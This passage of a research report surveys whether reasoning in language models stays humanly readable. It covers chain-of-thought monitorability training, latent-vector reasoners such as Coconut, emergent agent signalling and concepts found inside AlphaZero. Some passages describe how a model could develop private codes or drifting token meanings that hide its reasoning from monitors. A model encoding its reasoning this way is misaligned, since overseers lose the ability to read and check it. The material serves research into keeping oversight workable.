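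OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model's chain of thought more controllable. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had reported that controllability was low in leading models and fell with more training after pretraining. The two studies suggest that the effect depends on the kind of training. Controllability mostly concerns a model's notation rather than its concepts. If a model can solve the same problem in two written styles, its method doesn't depend much on either.

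### Training that makes reasoning readable again

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a model's written reasoning and then tried to repair it. They started with OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B and rewarded it for short chains of thought. Another language model scored each chain from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether an unaided person could understand it) and for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning behind the answer). They combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product.

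The table below gives the average scores on three sets of questions, along with what the repair achieved after 200 steps of damage.

| Questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

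The scores in the first column are close to the maximum, so this model's reasoning was almost entirely readable to begin with. This shows that training a large reasoning model does not inevitably produce illegible text. The damage was modest, and some of it came from missing steps rather than strange words.

The repair rewards a chain of reasoning for making the model's answer easier to predict. The model writes several chains and answers for each question. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and an average probability of 0.3 over all the chains in the group, the ratio is 3. The reward is the logarithm of this ratio, divided by the answer's length. A vague chain that would suit any answer gets almost no reward. The training concentrates on the least informative chains.

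By itself, this reward could encourage a private code. The model could write "river" before answering 340 and "lake" before answering 408, and each word would predict its answer perfectly. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model if its response to a chain differs too much from the original model's response to the same chain. If reading "river" didn't make the original model more likely to answer 340, the new model is penalised for using it as a code for 340.

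Xiong and colleagues improved their models by a simpler method. After 600 steps of training on mathematics, programming and science, they trained the models for another 600 steps on tasks that require following instructions exactly. The larger model's highest score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 when it trained without such tasks. The smaller model's highest score was 0.566, compared with 0.420.

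The penalty that Anwar and colleagues use is the closest to a direct defence against new meanings, but it only holds a model to the meanings in the copy it starts from. If earlier reinforcement learning had already given "marinade" a private meaning, the penalty would help preserve it. A developer who wanted words to keep their human meanings would need a reference copy from before the drift began, and that copy might not be able to solve the problems that the later training targeted.

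## What has been found inside models that reason in hidden states

People can at least read a written chain of thought, even when it drifts, but researchers have to decode the vectors of hidden reasoning before they can ask whether the concepts in them are human. They have done this decoding most often with Coconut.

### How Coconut learns to reason in vectors

Coconut's training replaces the written steps of a solution with vectors in stages. For the grade-school problems in GSM8K, Hao and colleagues replaced the first three steps with two vectors each. A last stage removes any remaining written steps, so the model goes from the question through six vectors to the answer. Each vector depends on the one before, so six vectors take seven passes through the model.

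The finished model solved 34.1 per cent of the problems, compared with 42.9 per cent for a model that wrote out its steps and 16.5 per cent for one that answered immediately. When Hao and colleagues skipped the earlier stages and trained the model only on the last one, it solved 14.4 per cent. The gradient could pass through all six vectors, but without the written steps, training didn't teach the model to fill them usefully.

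### Several next steps at once

The best-known claim about Coconut is that one of its vectors can represent several possible next steps. The evidence comes from ProsQA, a set of logic problems about made-up categories. In one problem, Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus, every grimpus is a rorpus, and many similar statements follow. The model has to work out which other category Alex belongs to by linking statements together, and some of the chains are dead ends.

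Hao and colleagues interrupted the model after one vector and made it continue in words. Its probability was spread over the four categories, with lempus highest at 0.33. After two vectors, it gave 0.87 to rorpus, which follows from grimpus and not from lempus, so the first vector had not committed the model to lempus. Across the test problems, the probabilities were more spread out after the first vector than after the second. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores every branch of a tree one level at a time.

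If they are right, Coconut follows several lines of thought at once, which is one of the things Sheffield and colleagues predicted hidden reasoners would do. But it would not be using new concepts, because each option is a category named in the question and breadth-first search is a textbook method.

The probabilities are also weak evidence of a search. Any language model that is unsure of the next word spreads its probability over several words, whether or not it is exploring them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues more generally that a pattern in the vectors may have nothing to do with why the model succeeds, so researchers should measure how much each vector affects the answer. The vectors with little influence often barely changed from one step to the next.

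### Whether the vectors do the work

Hao and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt that the vectors helped much on ProsQA. They trained one version of the model through the same stages but with pause tokens in place of the vectors, and it solved 96.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 97.0 for Coconut. A version with nothing in place of the vectors solved 95.5 per cent. The vectors did make a difference on GSM8K, where the version with pause tokens did worse than Coconut, solving 24.1 per cent.

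*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) is the most thorough study so far, and it covers Coconut and CODI. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used each method to train two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The problems came from ProsQA, an easier logic test called PrOntoQA, and an enlarged version of GSM8K.

The researchers first cut the reasoning short. Each model normally used six vectors, and they made it answer after five, four, and so on down to none. On the two logic tests, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six. Models that reasoned in words needed, on average, between 47 and 98 per cent of their written steps before their answers settled.

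Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning through vectors, so that all three methods had the same training. The GPT-2 version of Coconut scored 94.2 per cent on ProsQA both when it reasoned through vectors and when it answered directly. Its advantage over other models therefore came from training on the written steps, not from the vectors. On the grade-school problems, reasoning through vectors beat answering directly by 5.9 percentage points in the best of four cases and did slightly worse in two.

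This makes the breadth-first search doubtful. The model may search while it reads the question, but it doesn't need the vectors to do so.

### Recovering the sums

Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore decoded only the grade-school problems, where the models did use their vectors, by applying the logit lens to each vector and keeping the ten highest-scoring words. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and she solves three crosswords and eight sudokus. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, 3 and 10 rank near the top for one vector, and 30 ranks first for the next. Later, 5 and 8 rank near the top just before 40 ranks first, and 70 follows.

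To check this on more than a thousand problems, they wrote a program that starts from the answer and works backwards, looking for each number of a known solution in an earlier vector. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, it found the standard solution in 54 per cent of the problems that the model got right. This rose to 65 per cent when the program accepted other valid solutions, and to 93 per cent when it could also take numbers from the question. For the other three models, the program found a solution in 65 to 71 per cent of correct answers with both allowances. Without numbers from the question, it found one in only 8 to 17 per cent, because these models mostly keep the results of their calculations and not the inputs.

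With ten words listed per vector, almost any solution might appear by chance. To check for this, the program also looked for solutions to five unrelated problems of the same length, and it found at least one only 2 to 8 per cent of the time. It also found a correct solution in 24 to 36 per cent of the problems that the models got wrong, but in those cases a wrong solution was more prominent in the vectors.

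The program must be given the solution beforehand, so it can't find an unexpected one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method starts with the top number in a vector, such as 30, and lists the calculations that could have produced it from numbers already available. It then changes the question to test them. If Carmen solves five crosswords instead of three, 10 × 3 becomes 10 × 5, and the top number should change from 30 to 50. The method makes three such changes for each step and joins the steps that pass into a complete solution.

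Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran this on 460 problems with suitable numbers. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they recovered a full solution for 93 per cent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, 84 per cent when it had to pass two, and 67 per cent when it had to pass all three. The recovery rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. They suggest that a model that skips steps is more likely to miscalculate. The results varied a lot between models, and moving Coconut from GPT-2 to Llama lowered the share by up to 49 points. In their abstract, they say they recovered solutions for a majority of correct answers, but in their results they say "nearly a majority".

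The Llama version of Coconut probably did most of the arithmetic in its ordinary layers and left little in its vectors to find. It solved 35.7 per cent of the problems, against 30.1 per cent for a Llama model that answered directly, and on average its answers settled after less than a quarter of its vectors. For this model, that is a simpler explanation of the solutions they couldn't recover than unfamiliar reasoning, although such solutions are the natural place to look for it.

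Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise similar results that other researchers have reported for CODI. Cywiński and colleagues found the first two intermediate results of three-step problems in the third and fifth vectors. They replaced these activations and confirmed that the model needed them. Liang and Pan found the intermediate values of short chains of calculation, but not the middle values of longer chains. Either the model skipped those values, or it represented them in a way that the researchers' tools didn't detect.

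All of these methods look for numbers and sums that people would use. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) takes a broader approach. It measures how closely the vectors correspond to a model's representations of written reasoning, then alters the vectors to see whether the output changes as expected. But this comparison, too, can detect only what written reasoning contains. If part of a vector matched nothing in written reasoning, that part could be a new concept, an unfamiliar encoding of an old one, or noise.

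### Reading a looped model layer by layer

Huginn is the looped model that Geiping and colleagues trained from scratch. They reduced its hidden states to a few dimensions and plotted how the states moved from round to round. The paths formed distinct geometric patterns, but these patterns don't show what the states mean.

Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to translate Huginn's states into words with adapted versions of the logit lens. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, Lu and colleagues found evidence against the idea that each round improves a rough answer, and against the idea that the rounds go through the steps of a solution in order, as a written chain does. The words also became less meaningful as the depth increased.

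This is the least human-looking result among the decoding studies, and Huginn is also the model that had no separate stage of learning to compress written steps. This pattern would make sense if the written steps made Coconut readable. But the lens may work badly on Huginn. The state that leaves the loop passes through two more layers before the model scores the vocabulary, and a lens that skips those layers may miss content that they would have turned into an ordinary word. Geiping and colleagues also did not use reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show its effects.

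### Drafts that consist mostly of guesses

DiffusionGemma is much larger, with 26 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind adapted its architecture from the ordinary language model Gemma 4. It fills a block of text with random tokens and revises all of them in up to 48 rounds, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. It passes the current draft and one vector for each position from each round to the next. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, this vector is a mixture of word embeddings, weighted by each word's probability at that position. The model's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 if these vectors count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable.

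To find out which figure is fairer, the DeepMind researchers removed most of the information from the vectors, keeping only the eight most probable words at each position or the words with a probability above 3 per cent. With either restriction, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it doesn't need the removed information for these tasks.

The researchers then checked the remaining words on 800 real user requests. Even in the first rounds, with the 3 per cent threshold, more than 85 per cent of the words matched or resembled a word in the finished text at the same position or within ten places of it. So the vectors were mostly guesses about what to write. With the eight-word limit, many more words were unexplained, particularly in late rounds, when the model already gives its first choice a high probability and the other seven are close to arbitrary.

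One experiment found reasoning that never appears in the output. The researchers asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model often wrote the 3 in an early draft, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". A person might do the same on scrap paper, so the hidden reasoning used a familiar concept.

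The order of the reasoning was less familiar. Asked to give the number of squares between 400 and 800 before explaining the answer, the model first wrote 9, then filled in the explanation and went back to change the answer to 8. For a while it also kept two versions of the sentence, one with room for a two-digit answer and one with room for a single digit. A reader who understands every word in every draft may still not know which words led to which. The DeepMind researchers therefore treat understanding a model's intermediate states as a separate problem from understanding how it gets from one to the next.

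These states are readable partly because they are weighted averages of word embeddings, which start out close to words. The researchers warn that a different architecture, or a large amount of reinforcement learning on outcomes, could make a model's hidden states much harder to read.

### What invented tokens might mean

*Thinking Without Words* calls its method Abstract Chain-of-Thought. Ramji and colleagues gave each model 64 invented tokens and let it write at most 128 of them per problem. A choice among 64 tokens conveys at most 6 bits, so a whole chain conveys at most 768 bits.

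The models went through the warm-up three times, and only the first round used random strings. During the reinforcement learning that followed, another language model scored each response from 0 to 10. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 82.4 per cent to 88.0 per cent after the warm-up and 90.8 per cent after reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, its accuracy was 82.0 per cent, slightly worse than before training. The invented tokens became useful only after the model had learned to store written reasoning in them.

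There is indirect evidence that the tokens carry content. Performance improved as the vocabulary grew from one token to 64, whereas a single repeated token could only have provided extra computation. Shuffling the tokens also lowered accuracy, by 4.2 points before reinforcement learning and by 7.8 points after it, so reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to their order.

The model also came to use a few tokens very often and most of them rarely, roughly as people use words. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that it reuses tokens for common concepts, but randomly typed text shows a similar pattern, so this is weak evidence that the tokens have meanings. The experiments don't show what any individual token means, so we can't tell from them whether the tokens are shorthand for the written steps or stand for new ideas.

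### A hidden stream beside the text

*Full-bandwidth transformer* trains models with 1 billion parameters in which the hidden state supplies the content of the next input, and the token controls how much of each part gets through. For the first three quarters of pretraining, the models train like any other language model. After that, some batches of text go through the model two or three times. On each repeat, the model combines the hidden state from each position with the next token's embedding. It has to predict the next word on every pass.

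This training makes the hidden stream more like human language, because the stream is useful only if it helps predict what people wrote. Wang and colleagues also use the same matrix to embed input words and to score output words, which keeps the hidden states and the word embeddings in compatible coordinates. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), which extends the design, notes that the last hidden state preserves information about both the word the model chose and those it could have chosen.

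Beyond that, little is known about what the states mean. In a test on artificial sequences, Wang and colleagues found that the early layers had better access to facts from the beginning when they received the hidden stream. Before instruction tuning, the models also tended to write shorter solutions with the stream, which would make sense if some of the working had moved out of the text.

A further result suggests that the stream contains no long private chain of thought. Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct a model's stored activations from its text alone. On four solutions averaging 420 tokens, three passes came within about 1.2 per cent of the original activations and gave the same most likely next word 99.88 per cent of the time. Three passes can follow the hidden stream over only a few tokens, so very little in it seems to depend on a longer hidden history. Reinforcement learning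 might change this by rewarding a model for carrying results further, but the methods Wang and colleagues suggest for it are untested.

### Hidden reasoning after reinforcement learning

Two studies from 2026 intervene on the vectors of models trained with reinforcement learning. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves. The model first learned from about 12,000 positions and written explanations in five parts, and vectors then replaced the explanations one part at a time, as in Coconut. During reinforcement learning, the reward depended first on whether a move was legal and then on how good it was. The share of legal moves rose from 48 to 61 per cent and the model stopped announcing checkmates that weren't on the board, but the quality of its moves stayed about the same.

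To test whether the vectors mattered, Kshirsagar replaced them all with one fixed vector that contained no information about the position, or added random noise to them. Neither made a difference, before or after reinforcement learning. Removing the vectors hurt performance slightly, but setting them to exactly zero reduced the share of legal moves to 1 per cent before reinforcement learning and 9 per cent after it.

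So reinforcement learning improved this model without making it rely on what its vectors contained. Any new chess concepts the model learned must be somewhere else, such as in the activations of its ordinary layers, so decoding the vectors would not find them.

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) gives more reason to think that the content of the vectors can matter. Its model, Switch, alternates between writing words and reasoning in vectors. On problems it had solved using vectors, setting them to zero lowered accuracy by 66.7 points, while replacing them with random vectors of the same size lowered it by 9.5 points. Kshirsagar's results show that zeros can badly disrupt a model even when it doesn't use the content of its vectors, so 9.5 points is probably the better estimate of the content's contribution.

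Reinforcement learning clearly affected when Switch used hidden reasoning. At the points where its training data marked a switch to vectors, the probability of switching fell from 0.85 to 0.48. Switch reasoned in vectors about half as often, and its accuracy when it did so nearly doubled. These measurements don't show whether the vectors began to represent anything different. The interventions in both studies don't show this either, because they test whether a model needs its vectors, and it can need them even if they contain nothing new.

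### How much the decoded models can tell us

The table lists the conditions under which each model learned to reason in hidden states or invented tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Started from a language model? | Trained on written reasoning? | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 124 million and 1 billion | Yes | Yes, replaced in stages | No |
| CODI | 124 million and 1 billion | Yes | Yes, through a teacher | No |
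| Huginn | 3.5 billion | No, trained from scratch | Only as part of its general training text | No |
| DiffusionGemma | 26 billion | Architecture adapted from Gemma 4 | It writes chains of thought | No large amount on outcomes |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | 3 to 32 billion | Yes | Yes, in the warm-up | Yes |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 1 billion | Ordinary language model for most of pretraining | In instruction tuning | No |
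| Kshirsagar's chess model | 14 billion | Yes | Yes, replaced in stages | Yes |

The clearest human concepts come from Coconut and CODI, which learned by compressing written solutions, without reinforcement learning. Many of those solutions were synthetic, but they used ordinary arithmetic. So even someone who thinks hidden-state reinforcement learning leads to alien concepts should expect to find ordinary sums in these models. If she gave that result a probability of 90 per cent in advance and a sceptic gave it 95 per cent, finding the sums would shift the odds in the sceptic's favour by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06.

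The tasks make the result even less surprising. Nearly any method of working out how long Carmen spent on her puzzles has to compute the time for the crosswords and the time for the sudokus. A model with no connection to human language might use the same two numbers. A better test would use problems that can be solved in several very different ways, including some that people haven't thought of.

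The studies show that reasoning in vectors is not enough by itself to make a model's concepts unreadable. Coconut's vectors received gradients from later text throughout training, and nothing required them to restate the steps they replaced. In many cases, a simple tool could still read the results of those steps from the vectors. Gradients through hidden states therefore don't always destroy human meanings, at least in small models trained entirely on human solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the training on written solutions may explain why their tools worked, and that the same tools might fail on a model with a weaker natural language prior.

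The most important case for the argument is a model that starts from human language and is then trained at length with reinforcement learning, with gradients passing through many hidden vectors that affect its answers. No model in the table fits this description. The chess model comes closest, but its output did not depend on what its vectors contained. Abstract Chain-of-Thought used substantial reinforcement learning, but its reasoning steps were sampled tokens, so no gradient passed from one step back to the previous one.

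Coconut did no better than a direct answer when it was trained only on questions and answers, and reinforcement learning alone gave the invented tokens no useful content. At this scale, neither kind of training produced a good private way of reasoning without written reasoning to start from. This is weak evidence against the idea that useful non-human concepts are easy to reach, but both experiments were short by the standards of leading companies. Ramji and colleagues think that much more reinforcement learning might have the same effect as the warm-up.

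## What systems trained without human language have learned

All the models in the decoding studies learned from human text at some stage, so any human concepts inside them could have come from that text. A system that never learned from text gives better evidence of what optimisation produces by itself. The most closely studied system of this kind is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

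### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes in a chess position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The network starts with random parameters. AlphaZero then plays itself repeatedly, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the results of the games.

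The only outside information AlphaZero receives is the rules of chess and the result of each game. It trains on no human games. The gradient passes through 20 blocks of hidden layers, and nothing in the training rewards activations for resembling human thought.

### Human concepts in the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched those layers for concepts that chess players use. They treated a concept as a function that turns a position into a number. For example, "has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, and "mobility" gives a score for how freely one side's pieces can move. They took many of these functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with human chess knowledge written into it, and added 116 of their own.

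For each concept, they trained probes, which are formulas that estimate the concept from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They repeated this for every layer and at many points in the network's training.

For many concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 training steps out of a million, and then improved quickly. One probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. In an earlier, longer version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that probes predicted Stockfish's overall assessment of a position with an r² above 0.75. They also estimated each piece's value in AlphaZero's evaluations by predicting those evaluations from the piece counts alone. The values settled close to those taught in beginners' books.

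So a system with no human examples arrived at many familiar concepts. But a probe finds only a correlation, and the network may have been using something that usually accompanies the human concept. The overlap with human concepts was also incomplete. As training went on, Stockfish's scores for threats and for material (the value of the pieces on the board) became harder to recover from the later layers. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to find anywhere in the network, although this may be because the probes could use only a few activations.

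Most probes stopped improving at about the tenth of the 20 blocks. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either choose the move or compute features that weren't on their list. When they broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in another chess-playing network with 270 million parameters. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers.

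Separate training runs of AlphaZero differed less in the human concepts they learned than in the moves they preferred. Probes of a second run showed that human concepts developed in much the same way as in the first. But the same training can produce different preferences when no move is clearly better. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. AlphaZero strongly preferred one of them in two runs and the other in two more, each time giving its favourite a probability of at least 85 per cent.

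### Concepts missing from human play

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from AlphaZero's own choices, because a list of human concepts can't reveal a new one. They picked positions where two strong versions of the program chose different moves, since the stronger version had presumably learned something late in training.

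For each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with worse lines that it had rejected. They looked for a vector that, when multiplied by the network's activations, gave a higher score at every step of the preferred line than at the matching step of a rejected one. Of the vectors that did this, they chose one with few non-zero entries. Such a vector stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases and the alternatives don't. (They reversed the comparison for plans that avoid something.)

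Many of these vectors could be meaningless or specific to a single position. To test each one, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions where the vector's concept applied. They trained it on some of those positions and kept the vector only if AlphaZero then did better on the others. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

The researchers then tested whether each concept was novel. They recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They tried to reconstruct each concept vector from the grandmaster directions, and separately from the same number of AlphaZero directions. A concept counted as novel if the AlphaZero directions gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This test removed 27.1 per cent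 of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

In the last block of the network's main body, activations from AlphaZero's games had 8,269 independent directions and those from human games had 7,857. This difference of about 5 per cent suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, but not that most of AlphaZero's play is foreign to people. The measure also covers only the moves that were played, so it could miss an idea that grandmasters understand but never use because they consider it too risky.

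Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
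|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. With so few players and no comparison group, this is a small proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned only to expect a strange move, though Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because experts look for unusual ideas all the time.

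### What the grandmasters learned

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth much less, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if Black had not moved the pawn.

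Chess players already know every part of this plan, including provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The combination is new, as is the judgement of when it works. Schut and colleagues could not state exactly what this puzzle had in common with others for the same concept, but the grandmaster who studied them still went from solving none of four to solving two of four. People can apparently learn part of a machine's concept from examples before anyone has a word for it.

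This is the best evidence that reward can produce concepts people lack, and it also suggests that people can understand some of them. But Schut and colleagues had already discarded every concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples, and they taught the rest to some of the best players in the world. We therefore can't tell from this study what share of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts people could learn. Players who find the right move in half of the puzzles are also still far from having learned the concept as fully as AlphaZero has.

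### Agents that invent their own signals

AlphaZero doesn't have to communicate with anyone. Researchers have also trained pairs of agents that are given no language and succeed only if one sends the other useful signals. The word "neuralese" comes from this work, where *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) used it for the vectors that such agents exchange. Training can adjust these vectors by backpropagation through the channel between the agents, much as Coconut's training adjusts its continuous thoughts.

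"Translating Neuralese" translated each vector that agents sent one another into the human phrase that would give a listener the most similar beliefs about what the sender had seen. In an experiment with pairs of bird pictures, the translations suggested that the agents relied on coarse attributes such as size and colour. In a similar game with colours, a simulated human listener did slightly better with translated messages than with descriptions written by people. The agents had apparently found a more effective way to tell colours apart, and it still worked when translated into ordinary colour words.

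Translation was much harder in a driving game, where two cars that couldn't see each other had to reach their destinations without colliding. The simulated human read a translated message and had to decide which of two situations the sender was in. It was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An agent reading the original vectors was right 85 per cent of the time. Much of the content was lost in translation, but the cause may have been either a poor translator or a difference between the agents' concepts and human ones. The translator could choose only from phrases that people had used in the game, so it couldn't express a new idea.

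*Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017) found that simple transformations of the agents' message vectors could turn a message into its negation, and that others behaved roughly like "and" and "or". These operations are familiar from human language, but nobody had built them into the agents.

*Neural Babel*, a 2025 UniReps project, tested how consistently such vectors express a simple rule. A speaker network saw five objects of various colours, shapes and outlines, some selected by a rule such as "blue" or "red and circle". It sent 12 numbers to a listener network, which had to decide whether each object belonged to the selection. The pair got 99.56 per cent of test cases right.

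If the speaker had a fixed vector for "blue", its messages for that rule would point in nearly the same direction whatever the objects were. Cosine similarity measures this: it is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Messages for the same rule had an average similarity of 0.908, but messages for different rules were almost as similar, at 0.865, because all the messages shared a large common component. After the researchers subtracted the average message, the similarity fell to 0.246 for the same rule and −0.069 for different rules, with a wide spread around both.

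The messages contained information about the rules but also other information, some of which may be ordinary, such as how many objects the rule selected. A translator network recovered the exact rule in 38 per cent of cases. It chose each word separately, and only 61 per cent of its outputs were well-formed rules. About 71 per cent of the well-formed rules picked out the right objects. The low overall score therefore reflects the translator's limitations more than the strangeness of the messages.

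*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) reports the least human result. One agent had to signal to another which of two pictures was the target. The two agents came to represent pictures in almost exactly the same way, but their representations did not capture what kind of object a picture showed. The agents still succeeded when Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the pictures with random noise. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) concludes that the agents' signals were not words for general concepts and probably compared shallow visual properties of the two pictures.

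These agents chose symbols from a fixed list, and reinforcement learning rewarded the choices that worked. The symbols took on meanings far from human ones, even though no gradient passed through them. This is evidence against the idea that sampling tokens is enough to keep concepts human. The agents had not been pretrained on human language, though, so their symbols had no human meaning to preserve.

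How human the signals become depends heavily on the task. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), agents in one game used 1,068 different messages for 3,000 objects. In another version, the agents saw the scene from different viewpoints, so describing an object's location was less useful. They settled on eight messages that mostly described colour. Small changes to the game barely affected how often the agents succeeded but could completely change what the messages meant.

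Other habits are also partly humanlike and partly not. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes agents that divided up meanings as economically as human languages do. It also describes agents that used their longest messages for the most common things, which is the opposite of what people do. According to *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022), agents can handle new cases well even when their messages, unlike human sentences, don't combine smaller meaningful parts.

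Playing chess well requires some idea of what the pieces are worth, but an agent can tell a dog from a sofa by the brightness of one corner of an image. Reward seems to produce human concepts when the task requires them, but otherwise a system may or may not learn them.

### Two theories of why learners might agree

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. It considers two learners that predict the same observations equally well but explain them with different hidden variables, and examines when one learner's variables are guaranteed to have a counterpart in the other's model.

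A variable must meet two conditions. It must account for everything that two parts of the data have in common, and it must be possible to work out from either part alone. The bias of a coin meets both. Once you know that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the first thousand flips don't help you predict the next thousand any better, and you can estimate the 70 per cent from either set. Anyone who predicts the flips well must therefore have something equivalent to the bias in their model.

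The paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee translation, but it argues only informally that real learning systems will tend to use variables that meet them. The guarantee also covers only observations that both learners predict equally well, and AlphaZero predicts the results of chess games better than people do. The theory still implies that an old concept that meets the conditions should have a counterpart in a better theory, which may also add new concepts. AlphaZero fits this description fairly well because it has both ordinary piece values and unfamiliar plans, but nobody has established that piece values meet the conditions.

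The Platonic representation hypothesis is easier to test. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different neural networks are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality" as they improve. Part of their evidence is that vision models and language models increasingly represent the same pairs of things as similar.

Huh and colleagues measured how much vision models and language models agree, using 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to the picture's own caption. If six of those captions belonged to six of those pictures, the score for that picture was 0.6. Better language models tended to agree more with vision models.

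*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with sets of up to a million items and found a weaker trend. In a small set, the nearest neighbours of a dog picture may be the only other animals, so two models can agree without making fine distinctions. In a large set, they must agree on which of thousands of dogs are most similar to the one in the picture. An overlap of about 1 per cent can be far above chance in such a set, but the paper interprets it as partial agreement on broad categories, not as convergence.

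*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) is more favourable. After correcting the scores for chance effects, it found that vision and language models represent similar relationships between things, both among close neighbours and across the whole set, and that the similarity generally increases with model size. The similarity was weaker when the test also required distances to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the original measure ignores distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

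Even strong agreement among these models would be weak evidence about a model trained by reward. People chose what to photograph, wrote the captions, and wrote the text that the language models learned from. Two models may agree because both copied human categories, rather than because the structure of the world leads every learner to those categories. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) offers some theoretical support for convergence, but between learners with similar data.

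Training for reward also requires different distinctions from training for prediction. A model that predicts captions has to distinguish spaniels from terriers because the people who write captions do, but an agent rewarded for fetching a ball needs neither category. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions, which are closer to the systems this report is about. Two models can also have similar representations without representing things as people do. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents developed representations that matched each other almost perfectly but didn't capture what the pictures showed.

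### How AlphaZero differs from a language model

AlphaZero is better evidence than the Platonic studies because its familiar concepts can't have come from human data. But in chess the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and the program can play as many games as its developers can run, each with an unambiguous result. The board and the rules also limit which concepts can be useful. People have studied chess for centuries, and programmers had already turned many of its concepts into functions that McGrath and colleagues could look for. Nobody has a comparable list of concepts for scientific research or for running a company, where there may be many more useful ways to divide up the problem.

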